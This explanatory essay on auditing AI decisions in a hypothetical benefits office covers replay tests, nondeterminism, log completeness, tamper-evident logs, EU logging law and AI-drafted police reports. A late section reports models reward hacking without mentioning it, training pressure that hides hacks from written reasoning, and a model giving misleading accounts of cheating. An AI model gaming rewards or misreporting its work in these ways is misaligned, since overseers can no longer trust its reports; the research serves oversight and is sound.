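The instability floor is how often the system gives different answers when the same case is run twice, averaged over the two versions of the case, and *d* is how much the changed fact shifts the probability of approval. If being foreign lowers every claimant's chance by three percentage points, *d*² is 0.0009. That adds nine reversals to the 870 from instability, so an auditor who only counted reversals would miss the bias.

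An auditor could detect an effect of nationality from the direction of the reversals. If nationality has no effect, about as many claims should succeed only in the citizen version as only in the foreign version. With a three-point effect, the split would be about 590 to 290. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend this kind of test. An auditor using it would need to replay only about 770 claims in both versions to have the same 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, compared with the 8,700 files needed for caseworkers.

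The man's own claim is harder to settle. If his chance of approval was 50 percent as a citizen and 47 percent as a foreigner, then by the earlier formula the auditor would need to run each version of his claim about 4,350 times. Software can do that, but the runs would show only that his nationality lowered his odds. Without the original random draws, nobody could say whether he would have been approved that day as a citizen.

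Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the variation. It eliminated inconsistent results in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and nearly eliminated them in the fourth. A model they used through a commercial service still gave inconsistent results in 22 of 960 comparisons.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. In a borderline case, whether the man gets his benefit could depend on how many other people were using the server.

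The lab asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. With software rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the new software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. An office that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower processing, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on the vendor to offer this.

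Some auditors now design their tests around this instability. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave language models invented pain patients and changed only the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. They compared answers to the same case with the same seed. In the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in those decisions.

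The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another. Similarly, a benefits office could run a flawless replay test for the effect of nationality while its choice of vendor changed the outcome of many more claims than nationality did.

### Facts that reveal other facts

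Changing the nationality field does not change the man's name, his birthplace or the phrasing of his letter. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), Chen and Xiao tested how much such details reveal. They wrote 620 versions of Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language and differed only in a section on community activities and interests. Nine language models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 75.7 percent of the time overall. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6 to 69 percent depending on the model. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés written by language models, found that gender was still easy to recover after identifying details and gendered wording were removed, but ethnicity was hard to recover.

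A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. When Chen and Xiao had the models score the résumés for real job descriptions, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. But an auditor who changes only one field can't tell whether the model is using the other clues. Changing the name and address as well makes it unclear which change caused a reversal. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, partly addresses this problem by testing the changes separately. One test makes Keisha male but keeps her name, and another renames her Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name, to see whether the name itself matters.

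A badly designed test can also make an algorithm appear biased. Chen and Xiao made models choose between pairs of résumés, and in one comparison, one group's selection rate was 39 percent of the Anglo rate. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 percent of pairs equal.

Even a perfect replay can mislead, as an example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows. Managers at a firm rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest score. An algorithm without gender data will treat all the ratings as equally reliable and underestimate the women. If it has that data, it can learn to give the women's ratings no weight. If an auditor switched the gender field and reran the cases, the algorithm without gender data would reverse none of its decisions, while the fairer one might reverse many. Felten's simplest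 check, that nobody gave the algorithm the group field, would also favour the less fair algorithm.

### Withdrawn models and closed ones

Vendors regularly retire old versions of the models they host. If the version that refused the man's claim has been retired by the time he appeals, the office may have a complete log but no model to replay it on. Knowing which version ran can also be difficult. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded the model names that their hosted service reported, but could not independently confirm them. An office can avoid both problems by using a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces) and saving a copy.

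Secrecy hinders replay less than other kinds of inspection, because an auditor can run a model without seeing its code or weights. A vendor could keep both private and still let a tribunal submit the altered claim, which is the kind of partial openness Felten wanted, but the tribunal would have to trust that the vendor had run the right version. Government agencies are in a weak position to insist on more. Kleinberg and colleagues note that many can't build such systems themselves, and that the firms they buy from resist disclosure to protect the value of their product.

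### One measure for people and machines

Human decisions can also be tested if enough records exist. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) used records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011 to test whether officers frisked equally risky people at equal rates. Officers are supposed to frisk someone only if they suspect a weapon, and 1.7 percent of frisks found one.

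The usual method is to compare people who match on everything in the record, but this can hide discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have missed that effect.

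Jung and colleagues' method, risk-adjusted regression, uses the recorded facts only to the extent that they predict what the decision-maker is entitled to care about. They first trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. They then applied it to the 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011, and fitted

probability of a frisk = *b*(group) + *c* × estimated risk.

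The difference between two groups' values of *b* is the gap in frisk rates between people who were equally likely to be armed. The last step is to test how far the gap would shrink if the risk estimates were wrong.

| Black and Hispanic pedestrians compared with white pedestrians | Extra frisks per 100 stops |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 to 14 |
| Adjusting for everything on record | 3 to 4 |
| Adjusting for risk only | About 15 |

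The gap grows after the risk adjustment because the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely to have a weapon, yet officers frisked them less. Adjusting for every recorded factor hides most of the gap, since officers' notes included items such as "furtive movements" that correlated with race but did little to predict weapons. To test the effect of missing information, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 items about the circumstances of each stop and re-estimated the risks. If information missing from the original data caused an error as large as this deletion did, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points.

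The calculation requires decisions, outcomes and facts about each case, but no access to whatever made the decisions, so the benefits office could apply it to both caseworkers and an AI system and compare the results. Jung and colleagues think language models used in hiring could produce large gaps of this kind, because their training doesn't guarantee that their recommendations reflect how productive applicants would be. They also ask whether officials would be obliged to adopt a tool that reduced such gaps, a question they say courts have largely left open.

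The police data exist because New York required officers to fill in a form after every stop. This recording mandate allowed researchers to measure bias across a whole force while people still made the decisions. It could not show whether an officer would have frisked a particular man if he had been white. The benefits office would also need to know which claimants were entitled to the money, and neither a caseworker's notes nor an AI system's log can establish that. Somebody would have to reinvestigate a sample of claims, including refused ones.

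## What a log must contain to settle a dispute

Every replay test starts from a stored case, and so does an ordinary complaint about what the office did and who approved it. An AI system can store everything it receives and does, but only if the vendor or the office sets it up to do so. Whether premise 1 holds in practice therefore depends on the records that current AI systems keep.

Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's AI agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information that should have stayed private. Somebody then has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues say that nobody could answer those questions with confidence for most agents now in use.

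### The five parts of a verdict

They write the finding that an auditor should be able to reach as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*).

Here *s* is the disputed action, *c* is its context, *ν* is whether the action complied with a stated rule, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each part depends on a separate condition, and the table applies these conditions to the benefits claim that the office refused in March.

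| Condition | Part | What the office's log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | *s* | The refusal, with the documents the system read and the letter it sent |
| Lifecycle coverage | *c* | Failed attempts, retries, warnings and approvals along the way |
| Policy checkability | *ν* | Every fact that the office's rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | *r* | The chain from the refusal back to the person who set the system to work |
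| Evidence integrity | *σ* | Protection against later changes |

A log can list every action and still be of little use if it omits the details needed to reconstruct them. For example, it might show that the system queried the income register at 10:14, but not whose name it searched, which months it asked about or what the register returned. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details it keeps for each one. If a query has four necessary details and the log keeps only the time, the log scores 100 percent on the first measure and 25 percent on the second.

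Lifecycle coverage matters because the last attempt can look legitimate by itself. The agent in the email example might first have tried to send a different message, been blocked, reworded it and then obtained a manager's approval. An auditor who sees only the database query and the final email can't tell whether the agent did the job properly or found a way around the rule. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the log covers and how much activity the missing ones contain, because a missing phase could have one step or a thousand.

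Responsibility is hard to trace when one system hands work to another. The office's system might pass the income check to a second agent, which picks another company's tool to query the register. If the log records only the tool, an auditor can't see who started the check or why the agent chose that tool. Bovens's problem of many hands then involves several pieces of software as well as the officials.

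Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs all five conditions, because if any one is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. They don't formally prove that five are enough. They also leave each organisation to set its own passing marks and offer no guidance on how complete a log has to be.

### One missing field

Policy checkability applies to rules that a computer can check against the log, such as "a caseworker must approve every refusal before the letter goes out". Such a check has three possible results: the office complied, the office violated the rule, or the log can't settle the matter. Nian and colleagues show that the log can never settle the matter if the rule depends on a field missing from every entry, however many other events the log holds.

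Suppose the office's log stores the claim number, the documents, the software version, every intermediate step, the decision and the time the letter went out. It has no field for approval. The rule and the log then compare as follows:

- fields the rule needs: decision, approver, time of approval, time of letter
- fields the log has: decision, time of letter.

An auditor can decide the question only if the log contains everything on the first list. If anything is missing and the system refused 5,000 of the year's 10,000 claims, the auditor can't tell whether the office followed the rule in any of those refusals. A caseworker may have carefully approved all 5,000, or nobody may have looked at any of them.

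Other rules can't be checked for the same reason. The office may also require that the approver has had training and is not the person who reported the claimant for investigation, and that two people approve any refusal worth more than €10,000. If the office has 20 rules and five of them refer to approval, an auditor can check only 15, or 75 percent. Storing more of the model's intermediate steps would not change that figure.

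A caseworker's file might show who made a decision more clearly than an AI system's log. A note that says "Income over limit", with her initials and the date, is a poor record of her reasoning, but it identifies her as the person who decided. The AI system's log could run to hundreds of pages without identifying who did.

Nian and colleagues call their finding "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. An auditor may also find evidence elsewhere. The office's computers log when staff open files, so if nobody opened the man's file in March, anyone who approved the refusal did so without reading it. But an opened file wouldn't prove that the caseworker approved the refusal.

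Adding an approval field in July would not help with a refusal from March, because no later analysis can recover a fact that the log never captured. A blank field is also a problem, because it could mean that nobody approved the refusal or that a supervisor approved it by telephone and nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that systems mark when each phase begins and ends. The office's system should likewise write "not approved" instead of leaving the field blank.

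This covers only rules that software can check mechanically. Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule beyond their method, because applying it requires judgement about what identifies someone. Many complaints about benefits also require judgement. A tribunal deciding whether the office gave enough weight to a claimant's illness could use the log as evidence, but it would still have to make that judgement itself, however many fields the log had.

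### Records that show tampering

The office could have every field it needs and still face the accusation that somebody edited the log after the man complained. Engineers guard against this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to write a second text that produces the same hash as the first. A hash-chained log works like this:

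1. The system writes an entry for the March refusal and computes its hash, say 7f3a. (Real hashes are much longer.)
2. The next entry includes 7f3a along with its own contents. The system computes a hash of the whole entry, say c219.
3. The entry after that includes c219, and the chain continues in this way.
4. In June, somebody changes a date in the March entry. Its hash is now 08be, which doesn't match the 7f3a stored in the next entry.

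A person with full control of the log could change an entry and recompute every later hash so that they all match again. Digital signatures make this harder. The signer uses a secret key to sign each entry or batch of entries, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't make a new one, so an intruder who rewrites the log without the secret key can't sign the new version.

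If the office holds the secret key, it can still rewrite its own log and sign it again. An outside body could prevent that by keeping the key itself or by receiving a copy of the latest hash every night. If the office then altered the log, the appeals tribunal would have a hash from March that no longer matched it.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels, from weakest to strongest: a log that anyone can edit unnoticed, one that allows additions but no deletions, a hash-chained log, and a signed log. Even a signed log can be wrong or incomplete. If the system never records an event, the chain has no break to reveal the omission, and signing an old log today does not show whether someone changed it yesterday.

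None of this technology is specific to AI. The office could hash and sign the caseworker's notes when she saves them, so that she couldn't secretly rewrite them before a hearing. An AI system's log is harder to alter undetected only if the office doesn't give her notes the same protection.

### How well agents keep records now

Researchers have little direct evidence on how complete the logs of deployed agents are. Nian and colleagues looked at published methods for testing, monitoring and controlling agents and found none that met all five conditions and only two that offered any protection against tampering. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separately reviewed 89 sources for *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They concluded that few documented deployments reliably met three requirements from start to finish: every important action could be traced to a person,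 stayed within what that person had delegated, and remained open to challenge afterwards.

Nian and colleagues used their scanning software to examine the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64 percent of the findings, a tool accepted whatever the language model sent it without checking. They use these results as a proxy for whether a system's records can be trusted, reasoning that a system an attacker can easily manipulate is unlikely to produce trustworthy ones. This is plausible, but a count of security problems doesn't show whether a program keeps a log or how detailed that log is.

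Scans of this kind also raise many false alarms. A later version of the same software produced 680 findings when it examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant, and then automatically marked 615 of them as probably mistaken. Most of the 615 concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The false-alarm rate may have been quite different for the six projects, where only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence category.

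There is more direct evidence that good logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the program checks the request against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. If the benefits office's system made 20 tool calls for each of its 10,000 claims, the checks and signatures would add about 28 minutes of computing over the year.

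The program stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of 500 harmless requests. However, its records identified the component that made each call but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

Besides taking time, keeping the log would raise a privacy problem. The office's log would contain the bank statements and medical letters of thousands of claimants, and under European data-protection law, organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but they don't show how much an office could leave out without losing something important to an auditor.

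They also tested what an auditor can recover from the final text when the logs are gone. Each agent slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key, too subtly for a reader to notice. An auditor who has the keys can then estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. In a harder test, with all the agents' identifiers removed, it identified the correct agent only 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 4 percent for rival methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable to assign blame. The method also works only if someone set up the patterns in advance, and a developer who planned for that could have kept a log instead.

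The researchers produced all three sets of results with their own tools, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They examined only open-source projects, so the commercial products a benefits office would probably buy could have better or worse records.

### What the law requires

European law will eventually require some of this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of its product after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. It mostly leaves open which events those are. aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

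The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must at least record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The benefits office's log lacks a field like the last one. The Act expressly requires it for face matching but not for benefit claims, although a regulator might argue that an office can't monitor its system properly without it.

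Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it, according to Baig and Kazmi's summary of that provision in *Article 19*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. The man who wrote in June about a refusal in March would be in time, but if he had waited until October, the vendor and the office could both have deleted the log without breaking the Act.

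None of these duties applies yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the change. It sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
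|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including decisions on essential benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. For public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. A benefits office that installed its system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act's logging rules applied.

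The Singapore Consensus companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for more detailed logs and makes auditability one of ten principles for managing risk. It recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their settings, its outputs, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected and how information it looked up influenced it. Organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs against tampering and set up alerts based on them. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

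Under the principle, the people an agent works for should also be able to inspect what it did on their behalf. At the benefits office, those people would be the staff. The man whose claim failed is not a user of the system, so he would still depend on the office or the vendor to show him anything.

The non-binding Consensus by Bengio and colleagues describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That goes further than the EU's rule, since Article 12 requires automatic logging but doesn't mention tampering.

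### Police reports drafted by AI

Axon, a company that makes police body cameras, also sells Draft One, which uses a version of ChatGPT to draft police reports from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's camera. The officer fills in or deletes bracketed gaps in the draft, corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies the report into the department's records. These reports can affect whether prosecutors charge someone and what a court believes, so a defendant may have good reason to ask who wrote a particular sentence.

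In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reviewed user manuals, emails and police records to find out whether anyone could tell which parts of a police report Axon's AI had written. EFF found that the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Axon's product manager for generative AI had told a panel that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

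Draft One's audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but contained none of the text. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the action was covered but not recoverable, and nobody could tell whether the officer or the software had written a false sentence. EFF pointed out that an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI.

Many departments couldn't identify which reports involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required officers to include a sentence mentioning Draft One, which staff could search for. Axon had this information. When a Colorado police department struggled to answer a journalist's request, a company representative wrote that Axon tracked the reports internally,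 and exported the list.

Axon's Draft One kept only the final report, which made its reports harder to audit than the typed ones they replaced. Axon defended this as existing police practice, saying in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that departments had long saved only the final, approved report. That is a fair description of typed reports, and nobody expects an officer to keep every draft, but a reader of a typed report knows that the words are the officer's. The best remaining evidence for a Draft One report was the body camera recording, which exists because departments record their officers.

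California then required departments to keep the drafts under Senate Bill 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1. AGORA's *California SB 524* shows that any report written partly or wholly with AI must include a notice that AI was used, the program's name, and the officer's signature confirming the facts. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

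EFF had warned that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with the bill. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the product's auditing features, which suggests that departments can keep the drafts. The obstacle in 2025 was Axon's design choice rather than a technical limit.

EFF called the California law a good first step and urged other states to follow California and Utah. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of departments adopting the tools in Michigan, where the Wayne County prosecutor has advised caution.

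Even in California, the record can fail to show whether the officer or the AI wrote a sentence. The law defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI, and doesn't require departments to keep later drafts. An officer who dislikes the first draft might generate a second one and work from that. If a disputed sentence appears in the signed report but not in the first draft, either the officer or the AI could have written it, and a defence lawyer could find out which only if the department had chosen to keep the second draft too.

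## Harms that records miss and events they invent

Suppose the benefits office repairs its log. Every refusal now has a named approver, the system signs every entry, and an outside body receives the latest hash each night. An investigator could then reconstruct anything the system did. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that such a record captures the harms that matter. The earlier calculation relied on this claim, with *r*, the share of harms captured, set to 1 for the AI system. But it included only wrong decisions, and an office can harm people in other ways.

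### Effects outside the file

The man whose claim the office refused in March falls behind on his rent, and in November his landlord evicts him. His sister takes him in and loses part of her housing support because another adult now lives with her. The office's log ends with the refusal letter, so it doesn't record the eviction or the cut to his sister's support. By November, the office could lawfully have deleted the entry.

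To find these effects, somebody has to follow claimants over time, by linking the office's decisions to court and hospital records or by phoning a sample of people a year later. The sample has to include people the office refused. An office learns from fraud checks when it has paid someone who wasn't entitled, but it rarely hears from the people it turned away. Caseworkers don't hear much more. One who has known a family for years might learn of the eviction, but one who decides 1,000 claims a year probably won't.

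The sister's position is common when AI agents act on other people's behalf. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company running the agent can have a complete technical trace while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and no way to get the mistake fixed.

Other people are missing from the log because they never apply. A woman entitled to support might open the online form, see that it asks for a scanned tenancy agreement, and give up. The web server may record her visit, but there will be no record if she never opens the form because a neighbour told her that the computer refuses everyone.

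Population statistics can reveal this kind of harm. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices. The number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent and stayed down. The drop was largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Deshpande and Li could see this only by comparing areas over time, because people who don't apply have no claim file.

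Those closures took away staff who could help with an application, so offices staffed by people probably serve some claimants better. An AI system that helps people fill in the form at any hour, in their own language, might bring in others who would never visit an office. The office could find out which effect is larger by surveying eligible people who don't claim.

If the office also deters 400 eligible people a year, it harms 900 in total, including the 500 it wrongly decides against. A perfect log captures only those 500, so *r* falls from 1 to 0.56. The office still remedies only 20 cases, now out of 900 instead of 500.

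### Small and shared errors

Some harms are in the log but look trivial one at a time. If the software rounds payments down and each of 5,000 successful claimants loses €2 a month, together they lose €120,000 a year. Hardly anyone will appeal over €24 a year. An auditor who thinks to check the rounding can find the whole loss in minutes and list everyone who is owed money, which is an advantage over paper files. Caseworkers doing the sums by hand would make mistakes that are harder to find but less likely to all go against the claimants.

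The log may not show how much work a request causes. If the system asks all 10,000 claimants for an extra document and each spends an hour finding it, the log records the requests but not the 10,000 hours claimants spent, which is roughly six years of full-time work. The office would have to ask claimants how long it took.

Errors that look minor in each office's log can also add up to serious harm for someone who deals with several offices. Suppose the man applies for three benefits from three offices, each of which wrongly refuses 5 percent of claimants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three wrongly refuse him is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three use the same model and it goes wrong about the same people, the chance could be as high as one in 20. Each office would report a 5 percent error rate in both cases. Caseworkers in different offices may share prejudices,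 so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but they are unlikely to overlap this much. An auditor would have to combine the three logs to find the people every office had refused.

### The loss of a hearing

The man may want to explain himself to someone who can change the decision. The log contains every word he typed, but it can't show that anyone with that power considered them.

People value a hearing even when it doesn't change the result. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work targets for students. Some students could comment beforehand, some only after the target was final, and some not at all. Those who commented afterwards still rated the procedure fairer than those with no say did, though those who commented beforehand rated it fairest. So a claimant who was rightly refused can still have lost something by not being heard. Surveys and complaints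 would reveal this if the office also asked the claimants who won.

Whether a caseworker does better than a chatbot depends on the caseworker. She can listen to a client, but she can also sneer at him over the telephone and leave no record, whereas a rude chatbot leaves a transcript. Her advantage is greatest if she has the authority to change the decision after hearing him. If she only reads out what the computer decided, nothing he tells her can change the decision.

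Published material on AI agents covers how their actions are recorded much more than how people can challenge them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources, 46 of them research papers and most of the rest technical documents and governance frameworks. They found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37 sources, ways to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for people to challenge an action in one. They chose technically detailed sources and counted only what was public, so some companies may have appeal procedures they haven't published. They argue that a service can follow its policy at every step and still leave the people it affects without recourse.

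### A bad rule, correctly applied

Suppose a benefits office counts any money in a claimant's account as savings. An insurer has just paid one claimant €15,000 for the wrecked van he needs for work, which puts him over the savings limit. The system reads his bank statement correctly, applies the rule and refuses him. An auditor checking the log against the rule would find that the system had complied fully.

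From the mid-2010s, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people across the country who had been overpaid benefits. Unless they supplied better evidence, it spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job had earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while claiming. Averaging gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the scheme treated them as having hidden earnings that did not exist and sent them a debt. It raised hundreds of thousands of debts before the government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for them. A replay test, which reruns the same calculation on the same records, would have reproduced each debt exactly and so would not have revealed the error.

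Evidence that a rule is harmful has to come from outside the rule, such as from a court's reading of the law, repeated complaints about the same problem, or staff. Before Robodebt, officials investigated many income mismatches by hand. An official who sees that a van payout isn't savings may query the rule or quietly make an exception. But the same discretion lets officials make exceptions only for people they like, and many have applied bad rules for years without objecting. The log is most useful after someone has shown that the rule is wrong, because the office can then use it to find everyone the rule affected.

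### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The office's log might contain the sentence "Savings of €12,000 exceed the limit of €10,000, so the claim fails." Although the log proves that the model produced those words before it refused the claim, the savings may not have caused the refusal.

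In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

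Both models date from early 2025, and multiple-choice questions may not need much written reasoning. A model working through a long benefits claim may have to write out more of its reasoning. Still, Anthropic researchers who study misbehaviour by newer models say they treat reasoning transcripts cautiously and also look at how the behaviour changes when they alter the situation.

Training can make the text less informative. A model can often earn a high score through a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

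| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure made the model mention hacking less often. If the 26 percent rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An auditor who searched the reasoning for admissions would have reported an improvement while the behaviour got worse. Similarly, American truck drivers kept to their electronically logged hours but sped more.

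A company can apply this pressure without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the process that scores the model. The error also affected two other models and went undetected for a long time. Scoring only the final answer may not protect the reasoning either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a small model on text puzzles with a penalty for using certain words in its final answer. Such a penalty can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both and because reasoning that looks safe tends to lead to answers that look safe.

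Some of a model's processing may never become text. According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI designed its Astra model to do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. An appeals tribunal couldn't read the numbers inside such a model, even if an office stored them.

A log of actions can expose a false explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 through tests that tempt a model to cheat. An automatic grader marked some attempts as cheating, but Fable's account was so convincing that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in Fable's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. peralice did the work in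 a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

People are also bad at reporting their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of those trials, and many who didn't notice gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

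The caseworker's stated reason, "income over limit", is therefore about as trustworthy as the model's sentence about savings. But an auditor can test the model's sentence by lowering the man's savings to €8,000 and rerunning the claim. If the system still refuses him, the reason it gave was at best incomplete.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Even a flawless replay starts from recorded facts, which can be false. From 1999 the UK's Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The Post Office held the self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches responsible for missing money. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the till held less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

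Some of the shortfalls did not exist. One fault was named after Dalmellington, the Scottish village where the screen froze while a user was confirming a delivery of cash. Each further press of the enter key recorded the delivery again, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000 that it had never received. Mondaq's *Building Trust in Software-Generated Evidence in Criminal Justice* notes that Horizon also allowed remote tampering. Signatures and hashes held by an outside body might have exposed changes that Fujitsu's staff made to a branch's accounts, but in the Dalmellington case they would have proved only that nobody had altered the false entries since Horizon made them.

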